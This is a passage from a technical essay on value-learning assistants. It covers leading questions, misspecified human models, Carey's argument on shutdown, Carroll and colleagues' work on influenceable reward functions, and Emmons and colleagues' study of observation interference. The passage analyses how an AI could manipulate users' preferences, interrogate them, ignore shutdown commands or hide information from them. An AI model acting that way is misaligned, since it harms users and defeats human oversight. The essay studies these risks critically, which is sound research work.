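- The intended reward function does not affect how the world moves, so the data carry no information about that.
- The rewards do not depend on the data.

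If the data are private and the rewards do not depend on them, the data can affect rewards only through the agent's own actions. The agent can then gain from influencing the data only by making them more informative. If the data also carry no information about how the world changes, the agent can learn only about the intended reward function from them. Under these conditions, the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for the human's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function (Everitt and colleagues, Claim 4).

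Each assumption can fail. For example, her answer is not private if a contractor also hears it and starts work as soon as she says yes. An assistant that wants the contractor to start then has a reason to get a yes, and one that thinks she is about to make a mistake has a reason to prevent it. Neither reason is about learning what she wants. This assumption routinely fails in assistance games, because breaking a block off a wall or pressing an off switch does more than inform the assistant. Claim 4 applies to an assistant that asks questions and hears answers, but answering questions is a small part of what people do around machines.

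Her wishes may also reveal something about the world. For example, she may want old files kept only if she has heard that an audit is coming. The assistant then learns about both the audit and her wishes from her answer, and it may prefer a question that reveals more about the audit and less about her wishes. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem for a different design, in which an agent that pursues its current objective might tamper with that objective because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

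Finally, suppose the designers want satisfied customers and give the assistant w extra points each time she says yes. The neutral question is then worth 4 + 0.5w and the leading one 1 + 0.9w. If w is above 7.5, the assistant asks the leading question, even though its beliefs about her are still accurate. A chatbot trained on ratings is in a similar position, because the human's rating is itself the reward.

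### Extracting information

Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent may get its information in ways the human would hate. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about her preferences. They consider the incentive to get more information desirable in many cases, since it is also why the agent asks her anything.

In the example with the two questions, the neutral question is worth 4 and knowing the truth for certain is worth 5. If an interrogation always got the truth out of her, the assistant would gain 1 by interrogating her instead of asking the neutral question. The gain grows with the stakes, so if the plan were worth plus or minus 10,000, the gain would be 1,000. A correct model of the human gives her some protection from interrogation, because frightened people say whatever will end the questioning, and an assistant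 that knows this will put little weight on their answers. But it doesn't protect her from methods that do reveal the truth, such as reading her private messages.

She is better protected if the reward functions that the assistant considers include her dislike of such treatment. The assistant then interrogates her only if it expects the information to benefit her more than the interrogation harms her. If the designers left this dislike out, the assistant counts the harm as 0, and even a small gain in accuracy is enough reason to interrogate her. Claim 4 doesn't help, because it is only about what the agent seeks and doesn't limit how the agent gets it.

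### Predicting an answer and interpreting it

The direct learner found the leading question nearly worthless because it used the same probabilities to predict her answer and to interpret it. Suppose instead that the assistant has seen many people answer leading questions and correctly predicts a 90% chance of a yes, but interprets the yes as if the question had been neutral. It thinks a yes makes the plan worth 8, so it values the leading question at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and prefers it, although the question's true value is 1.

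| How the assistant treats the leading question | Value it gives the neutral question | Value it gives the leading question | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts and interprets the answer correctly | 4 | 1 | Neutral |
| Predicts the answer correctly, interprets it as if the question were neutral | 4 | 7.2 | Leading |
| Predicts and interprets the answer as if the question were neutral | 4 | 4 | Either |

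The figure of 7.2 is a sign that something has gone wrong, because even knowing the truth for certain is worth only 5. The assistant's beliefs are also inconsistent. It now gives the plan a probability of 0.5, but it expects to give it 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average after the leading question, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

The assistant in the last row is just as wrong about what a yes means, but it has no reason to prefer the leading question. It predicts the human's answers with the same wrong model it uses to interpret them, so it expects a yes only half of the time. If it happens to ask the leading question, she loses 3 on average. Such a learner may even choose a bad question, mistaking it for an informative one, but it never expects to gain by making her say yes regardless of what she wants.

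Coherence also limits the damage once the prediction is right. If the odds are even and she says yes 90% of the time, her probabilities of saying yes in the two cases must average 0.9. Neither can exceed 1, so they differ by at most 0.2, and no coherent learner can value the question at more than 1.

Everitt and colleagues' algorithm for the direct learner is coherent in this way because a single model both generates and interprets the simulated answers. A system with separate parts may not be. Engineers might train one network to predict how users will respond and write a fixed rule for what the responses mean. As the network sees more users, it gets better at predicting which phrasing will get a yes, but the rule still treats every yes alike, so the system's incentive to influence users' answers grows.

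### Why the assistant cannot learn the human model from data

Everitt and colleagues explain why the assistant can't also learn from data how to interpret her answers. It sees her answers, so it can check its predictions of them, but it never observes the intended reward function or the rewards that depend on it. The designers therefore have to specify how her data relate to what she wants.

Suppose the assistant's records show that people say yes to half of its neutral questions, and that half of its plans are wanted. People who say yes to 90% of the plans they want and 10% of those they don't would produce these records. So would people who do the reverse, or who answer by flipping a coin. Asking people afterwards whether they were happy doesn't resolve this, because the assistant has to interpret that answer too.

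Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns her wishes into behaviour, mistakes included. They assume that the assistant can already predict her behaviour perfectly in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Every possible reward function still fits, because each can be paired with a planner that produces her actual behaviour.

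The natural reply is that the simplest explanation is probably the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and they find three absurd explanations among the simplest:

- She wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment and always gets it.
- She wants to avoid everything she does and always fails.

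On AXRP, Filan described the reverse of the sensible explanation, in which she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. This explanation is also about as short as the sensible one. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail a realistic account of human error needs. For example, it would have to explain why seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People can judge each other's wishes and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of them will be enough for a machine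 to infer the rest.

### What a wrong human model costs

Designers have to supply the human model, so it will contain errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, small errors in the model lead to large errors about what the human wants. When people choose among a continuous range of actions, for any set of recorded behaviour one can construct a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's in every situation, but whose reward function is very far from the one the learner infers. The construction is contrived, since it makes her differ from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

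Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring bound:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true human ‖ model)]

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. KL measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and the bound averages it over the situations the human encounters. The constant c comes from the condition, which roughly requires that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems. In the paper's experiments with gridworlds, a moon-landing game and recorded human play, small errors in the model of the human did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

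This bound offers little reassurance about the leading question. It applies to a learner that receives recorded behaviour, and the bound averages the model's errors over the recorded situations. An assistant that chooses its own questions also chooses the situations. If it predicts answers better than it interprets them, it will seek out the situations where its errors make an answer look most valuable.

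Learners often wrongly assume that people are roughly rational. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), this error harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person sees only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a better one further off. A learner that assumes she sees both concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one.

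A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both wrongly concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts. In the paper's gridworld simulations, the median loss from such mistakes was zero. Some kinds of mistake even cancel out on average. If she would make the same choice from either set of options, wrongly adding options helps as much as wrongly omitting them hurts.

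The damage was greatest when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person and also didn't know about some of the options she did have. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included all of her options and some extra ones. In one example, the person can choose only between two bad routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. The robot thinks she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, which makes her choice the worst on its list, so it concludes that she likes long walks and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, because the robot is then less likely to conclude the opposite of the truth.

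### When the wrong model overrules the human

These errors matter most when the human tries to correct the assistant. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug that a value learner treats a shutdown command as evidence. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that it is a feature. In their setup, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far before deciding whether to obey. If its model of her is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes, it does better than a robot that always obeys, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her.

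In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant things was more obedient and still reached the full benefit in the end. An assistant that doesn't know she could mind being interrogated makes the first, more dangerous kind of error, since it has no good explanation for her telling it to stop. Misjudging how often she makes mistakes was harmless for a robot that picks the preferences that best fit her orders, because it changes the estimated strength of those preferences but not which action is best. The same misjudgement can mislead a robot that also weighs her orders against its prior beliefs.

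Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot starts by obeying every order, and for each one it checks whether preferences inferred from that order alone would lead it to the same action. If the robot has the right features, they almost always should. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot that used this test did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

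Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues the other side (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). In his example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the system believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever she says, because it believes that action is better in either case, and it treats her order as a mistake. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and the action is harmful, she loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so she does worse on average than if she had never switched the system on.

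Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system ignores that too. The theorems that favour deference don't apply here, since they assume that the system's beliefs about her reward are correct given the evidence, and a system with the wrong reward formula will never have such beliefs.

Carey also shows how a faulty system can pass the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose it can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and does the bad one whenever it tries to do either. During the trial period the human keeps choosing the good action, the system registers the action it expected, and its model looks perfect. It then starts acting alone and does the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, it will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

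His remedy is a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. In his example, a hard-coded shutdown command raises the expected value to 0.9. The human orders the safe action, and if the system takes the risky one anyway, she shuts it down before it does any harm. But if the faulty system can take a route where the command isn't available, it does, and the expected value is negative again.

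## Changing what the human wants

The assistant in an assistance game can be wrong about the human's reward parameter θ but cannot change it. Newer versions of the game, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), keep this assumption. But real people's wants change, partly because of what they read, watch and talk to. If the assistant can change θ, it can also raise its reward by leading the human to want whatever is easy to provide.

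Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. Suppose its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. The assistant can then best meet that goal by ignoring her first request and supporting the fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

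To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set of reward parameters and lets the assistant's actions change the human's parameter along with the state:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the next parameter is θ′, given the current state s, parameter θ and action a. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps taken while the human had a different θ. So a person who is energetic now can have a view about how the assistant should treat her when she is tired.

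Carroll and colleagues call θ the human's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences because current methods of learning rewards from people mix them together. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a full stomach or a corrected belief as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that anyone can separate these factors cleanly.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

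In their main example, an assistant can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score the assistant's actions like this:

| Assistant's action | Score by unconverted Bob | Score by converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

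Suppose that the assistant maximizes real-time reward, which scores each step by the reward function that Bob has at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him the theories every time earns −100 for the first step, while he still objects, and 100 for each later step:

−100 + 100(H − 1)

Over two steps this comes to 0, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it is 100 against 30, and over ten steps 800 against 100. The best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to convert him. (The horizon is the number of steps that the agent counts when it plans.)

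The assistant is never wrong about Bob. It knows that he objects at first and is pleased later. A correct human model prevents an assistant from gaining by misreading a person, but here the assistant gains by changing what Bob wants and then reading him correctly.

Even if Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist and scored the first step at −10,000 instead of −100, converting him would still be the best policy once the horizon reached 113 steps. Bob could lower his score further as the horizon grows, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Adding up the scores makes sense only if a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and economists and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible.

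Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person rejects both before and after it. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so she still prefers inaction by 5 points but scores both options higher. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 185. By her original reward function, the influence plan is worth 5 and inaction 50. By her new one, the plan is worth 205 and inaction 250. The assistant has sacrificed reward with certainty, as the child did in order to ask the mother.

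Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that someone might defend the assistant here by pointing out that the person ends up with higher reward. But they think the assistant should respect her judgement when every version of her agrees.

### Normative ambiguity

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, whatever the human's actual state at the time. A Dynamic Reward MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the human could come to have. The case of the person who always prefers inaction by 5 points is unambiguous. Bob's case is ambiguous because unconverted Bob wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing them.

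Most people would side with unconverted Bob, since converted Bob exists only because of the assistant's influence. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition with a different story that uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and sitting on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can do nothing or nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores the trainer's inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. The nudge energizes her, and she then scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she will be tired again and won't want one. Many people would side with energized Diana, though others would call the nudge paternalistic.

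Bob's and Diana's cases have the same model with different labels. Any rule that chooses a policy from the model alone must either convert Bob and nudge Diana or leave both of them alone. Someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but protect Bob therefore can't use such a rule.

Carroll and colleagues partly accept that the model is missing whatever distinguishes the two cases, and that designers should add it. But they doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from people, especially as numbers. A social media system, for example, influences people's hobbies, travel and politics all at once, and nobody could settle every such case by hand.

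Making θ part of the state and using one reward function that depends on it doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose which version of the person scores each step. The most obvious choice is real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designers have chosen how to score whole histories, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function, so the difficulty is entirely in choosing how to score them.

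### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways for an AI to choose which of a person's changing wants to serve. One of their examples is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to pursue this ambition. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

| Notion of alignment | What counts | Bob | Derek |
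|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His reward function at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | His reward function at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | His reward function at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he starts that way | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The reward functions he would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
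| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave his natural development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | His present reward function, one step ahead | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he starts that way | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers select | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
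| ParetoUD | Every reward function he could have, compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward leaves the most room for influence, because it counts only the preferences the person ends up with. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100 by his resulting preferences, while leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots with RLHF, where people compare responses after reading them. A response that flatters the reader or hides information may have changed her judgement by the time she gives it. Real-time reward most resembles recommender systems that learn from clicks, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. How trained recommenders and chatbots actually affect people is a separate, empirical question.

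Initial reward can lock in whatever the person wanted at the start, though it looks safer because an assistant that scores everything by her first reward function seems to have no reason to change it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his reward function, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him the theories. If he drifts back to his natural state, the assistant converts him again, although he now objects. Relearning his reward function from time to time may not free him, since converted Bob would ask for more of the same. The paper describes a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. If the designers learn a patient's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over long conversations, it may encourage the patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

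The assistant can also have a reason to move someone away from the preferences it is serving. Derek's initial reward function favours becoming a poet, so the best policy under that function is to make him a poet and keep him one. Once he is a poet, he scores every step at −10. An assistant that faithfully follows a person's original wishes can therefore make him miserable indefinitely.

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring the assistant with the reward functions that the person would have had if the assistant had done nothing. It is related to path-specific objectives, which exclude some of the agent's effects through the human from its score. Natural shifts reward protects Bob, but Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. The assistant also isn't rewarded for helping people improve their preferences faster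 than they would alone.

Privileged reward works well if the designers select the right reward function. They might pick Derek's ambition, or they might pick what the person would want if she knew more and thought faster, but nobody has a reliable way to find out what that is.

Under the remaining two notions in the table, the AI avoids harmful influence in Bob's and Derek's cases by doing nothing. Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that would change how the person's reward function develops, and in most of the paper's examples only inaction satisfies this constraint.

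ParetoUD is the proposal that Carroll and colleagues designed to permit good influence. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction under every reward function that the person could come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop), for every θ

Here π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better under some reward function and at least as good under the rest. It could teach a pupil something that changes what she wants, if every version of her would approve. But an objection from any one version rules a policy out, so the assistant leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

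Carroll and colleagues also say that this test guarantees that the system harms no version of the person, but one of their examples makes me doubt it. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a reward of −1. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, although anxious Charlie then scores each day at −5. The test applies each reward function to both plans, and the anxious reward function includes the penalty for worrying whichever plan it scores. The penalty therefore cancels out, leaving only the gain from drinking more. In this model, no reward function can penalize its own creation. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess, and note elsewhere that it may help to let reward functions score changes from one reward function to another.

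### Longer and shorter horizons

Since converting Bob benefits the assistant only from the third step, a designer might try to prevent it by making the assistant plan less far ahead. Researchers had disagreed about this approach: some recommended short horizons, others gave examples of influence that benefits an AI within a single step, and one suggested that longer horizons could remove some kinds of influence.

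Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the assistant with one that always does nothing. A policy influences the human if her reward function develops differently under it than under inaction. There is an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy does so. This definition covers more than influence as an instrumental goal, because it includes side effects. For example, an agent whose only objective was to act as randomly as possible might change her preferences even though it had no use for doing so.

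Their theorem covers a simple class of cases. The human starts with one reward function, a particular action in a particular state switches her to a second, and she can never switch back. Nothing happens by chance, and there are finitely many states. Suppose the assistant can reach a higher long-run average real-time reward per step after the switch than it can without it. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies switch her.

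The proof works because reaching the switch takes a fixed number of steps and incurs a fixed loss. Over a long enough horizon, the gains from later steps outweigh that loss. This is why a stronger objection from Bob only delayed his conversion. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, since he reverts when the assistant does nothing, but the same comparison of loss and gain does.

A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to influence the human if the benefits of influence fade. In another of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step and eventually going below zero. Over five steps, influence earns 4 in total and inaction earns 5. Influence earns more at every horizon from six steps (10 against 6) to 15 steps (19 against 15). At 16 steps, influence earns 15 and inaction earns 16,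 and inaction stays ahead at all longer horizons. A designer who found no incentive at five steps and none at 20 might wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

Short horizons create an incentive to show clickbait, which raises a user's engagement now but makes her trust the recommendations less later. A system that counts only the next click shows clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the lost trust and shows ordinary news instead. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also plan far enough ahead to benefit from making users addicted. If addicting users becomes worthwhile at a shorter horizon than the one needed to avoid clickbait, no horizon avoids both.

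It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016, YouTube's system chose videos one at a time, each to maximize how long the user would watch during the whole session. Because session length depends on what the system recommends later, its estimate of each video's value already included the effect of later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, it should in time approach the behaviour of a system that plans for the long term.

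### Would uncertainty remove the incentive?

In all these examples, the assistant knows every reward function the human could have and how each action would change her. A real assistant would have to learn this. Carroll and colleagues outline a method that pools data from many people. It assumes that two people in the same cognitive state score things the same way, and that cognitive states change in the same way for everyone. They think assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because the problem of whose preferences to serve remains even when the assistant has nothing left to learn.

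But a value learner defers because it is uncertain, so uncertainty might help here as well. Suppose that the assistant doesn't know whether Bob can be converted. It gives this a probability q, and over ten steps it can show him one conspiracy theory, see how he reacts, and stop if he is immune. If he is susceptible, the plan earns 800. If he is immune, it earns −100 and then 10 for each of nine steps, which makes −10. Doing nothing earns 100. The assistant tries to convert him if

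800q − 10(1 − q) > 100

which holds when q is above about 0.14. So an assistant that thinks Bob is probably immune may still try it on him. Asking him first doesn't help either, because he will say that he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the assistant has already counted his objection as −100.

Another approach is to make the assistant uncertain about whether Bob's judgement before or after conversion should count, and to treat the answer as a fixed fact it has to learn. Let p be the probability that converted Bob's reward function is the right one. Over ten steps, showing him the theories throughout is worth 1,000 points if that function is right and −1,000 if it is wrong. Doing nothing is worth −1,000 if it is right and 100 if it is wrong. The assistant therefore converts him when p is above about 0.35 and leaves him alone when p is lower. This uncertainty can protect him,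 although the threshold depends on treating points under the two reward functions as comparable.

Ideally the assistant would ask Bob which reward function is right. But whether or not he has been converted, Bob will probably tell it to go by what he wants at the time. The assistant can predict both answers, so it learns nothing from either unless its human model already treats Bob's judgement as more reliable in one of the two cases. If it believes whatever Bob says when asked, its learning process is riggable, because it can convert him before asking. If its designers tell it to trust the judgement people had before it influenced them, it will leave Bob alone, but it will also leave Diana on the couch. Observing people more closely can't settle which rule is right, because that requires a further normative assumption about whose wishes count.

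### Preferences that change on a fixed schedule

In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human's preference may differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. Both players maximize the total real-time reward, which scores each round by the human's preference in that round. This objective is harmless here because the assistant's actions can't affect her later preferences.

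The learning algorithms in the paper depend on this assumption. They guarantee that any shortfall in the players' average earnings per round, below about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, shrinks towards zero. The paper's appendix gives an example in which an adversary chooses each preference after seeing how the players have behaved. The human has one of three preferences in each round but only two signals, and both players earn 1 if the assistant guesses her preference. In hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would always have guessed correctly in at least two thirds of the rounds, by giving up on the rarest preference. But in each round the adversary can find a preference that the players will guess with a probability of at most one half. If they guess two of the preferences more often than that, the assistant must usually read each signal as one of those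 two, so it guesses the third less than half the time. The players therefore earn at least one sixth of a point less per round, on average, than the best pair, however long they play.

Unlike an adversary, which tries to make the players fail, an assistant that could choose the human's preferences would try to succeed. In the same game, it could make her settle on one preference and guess that one every time. It would then earn the maximum score in every round, so a high score shows that an assistant is serving the human well only if it cannot change what she wants.

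### Governing the change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI assistants will inevitably influence people's preferences, and that alignment should regulate how they do so. They draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. These layers change over time, and people partly construct them by interacting with others and their tools. After a difficult choice, people often come to value the option they chose more, especially if their preferences were weak beforehand. Even asking someone what she wants can affect the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same.

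This complicates the idea of a neutral baseline. An assistant that only asks questions may still influence the person it asks, because the wording of a question may help create the preference the assistant is trying to learn. The layers also suggest another reading of Alice's request for fast food. Perhaps she never changed her mind about her health, and the request came from a momentary want that her first instruction was meant to overrule. The assistant would then have a reason to refuse her, but it would need some way to tell this from a real change of mind.

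Kanwal and Tran use control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, to model how an AI system's actions affect both the world and the human's preferences. They want those preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and empowering. These aims are reasonable, but each requires the kind of judgement that the cases of Bob and Diana show to be difficult. After his conversion, for instance, Bob might endorse his new beliefs even on long reflection. Kanwal and Tran say openly that someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

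Some researchers study deliberately influencing people to make their preferences easier to learn. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines influencing people so that their preferences better fit the human models that RLHF systems assume. If people can learn to express what they want more accurately, both they and the system benefit. But this approach changes people to fit the model, whereas the usual remedy for a wrong human model is to change the model. A designer would need to check that people were learning to express their preferences and not adopting new ones.

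Carroll and colleagues adapted the story of the reluctant poet from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit argued that a person's ties to herself decades later are a matter of degree. If so, weighing her present wishes against her future ones is somewhat like weighing one person's wishes against another's, and adding up her satisfaction over a lifetime requires comparisons as doubtful as those between two people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive account of what is optimal when preferences change.

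They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without any such account. Parents, teachers and friends change what others want all the time, and people can usually tell a good teacher from a cult leader without a theory of changing selves. Societies also hold elections, although there are proofs that no voting system has every property one would want. An assistant might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without an optimal rule.

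I think this is a good reason to expect that acceptable behaviour exists, but a weaker reason to expect that training will find it. Unlike a friend who encourages Diana to exercise, an agent that maximizes any of the eight objectives searches through every way of changing her, within the limits the objective sets, for the one that raises her satisfaction most.

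## Choosing what the human sees before she responds

An assistant can influence what a person does without changing what she wants, by choosing what she sees before she decides. This can't happen in the original assistance game, because both players see the whole state of the world. In practice, an assistant may read dozens of web pages and show the user only a paragraph. Emmons and colleagues therefore study partially observable assistance games, in which each player sees only part of the world and the assistant's actions can affect what the human sees. Although the human and the assistant still share one reward function, the assistant sometimes has a reason to give her a worse view of the world than it could.

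### What counts as interference

Suppose one thermometer shows the temperature in degrees and another shows only "warm" or "cold". Someone who reads the first can work out what the second shows, but someone who reads the second can't recover the number. The number is the more informative signal. In general, a signal P̂ is at most as informative as a signal P if there is a rule F, possibly one that involves chance, such that

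F(X) ~ P̂(· | s) whenever X ~ P(· | s), for every state s

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". The same rule has to work in every state of the world, because the person who applies it doesn't know which state she is in.

The assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative signal. Requiring the same effect excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as fixing a leak before reporting it.

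The definition has gaps, which Emmons and colleagues list in an appendix and consider minor because their results don't depend on them. For instance, it ignores what the human already knows. Suppose the assistant can show her either a new and useful fact or the version number of her operating system, which she knows, but not both. Showing her the version number doesn't count as interference, because neither signal contains the other's information. People often keep each other uninformed with true but useless facts, and a designer who used this definition as a test would miss that.

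Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because the human can keep calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If she knows that the assistant deletes error messages from a log, an empty log leaves her uncertain but doesn't mislead her. She doesn't need to know exactly what the assistant does, as long as she has calibrated probabilities for the policies it might follow. But few users of a real AI system know that much about it, and the same deletion would deceive an uninformed user by giving her a false belief.

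### Passing on what only the assistant knows

If the assistant sees nothing that the human doesn't see, it never needs to interfere with her view (Theorem 4.2). In any optimal pair of policies where the assistant blurs her view, it could instead show her the full view, and she could blur it herself with the rule F and act as before. The payoff would stay the same.

This argument fails when the assistant has information she lacks, because it can then signal to her through what it hides. In the paper's example, a programmer wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on her machine. She sees which are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. It can't talk to her, but it can remove versions from the list before she reads it. Both get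 a reward of 1 if she installs a version that is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose five versions are available. In the model, every combination with at least one working version is equally likely, so if the assistant removes nothing, the version she picks works with probability 16/31, or about 52%. If it removes the incompatible versions, any version she picks will work. Leaving the list alone is the only action that doesn't interfere, so every optimal pair of policies involves interference (Proposition 4.4).

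Even if she doesn't know about the filter and takes the list at face value, which Emmons and colleagues call observing naively, she can still choose correctly. But she will then believe that the missing versions are unavailable, and may say so to a colleague who needs one. The game doesn't penalize this false belief, because it rewards only the installation.

The assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can tell her which versions are compatible. Theorem 4.5 generalizes this. If the assistant has a channel large enough to send her everything it observes, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it doesn't interfere and she takes what she sees at face value.

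### Judging the whole policy

A programmer who knows the assistant's rule can learn from the filtered list which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. But she no longer knows which incompatible versions were available. Since each list gives her information that the other doesn't, the assistant's policy isn't less informative than showing everything, although each removal, taken alone, makes the list less informative.

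Emmons and colleagues therefore give another definition for policies. An assistant interferes at the policy level if, at some step, it could have chosen its actions by another rule that has the same effects on the world and the rewards but gives the human a more informative signal. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference (Theorem 4.7). One such pair uses the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the world. Any more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal, because she could ignore the extra information. But it would leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the choice of the first policy.

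Another example in the paper shows how much the two definitions differ. By default, a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has some hints about the temperature and replaces the number with its best estimate. Every replacement removes a genuine reading, yet a human who knows the policy learns more about the weather than she would from the original number.

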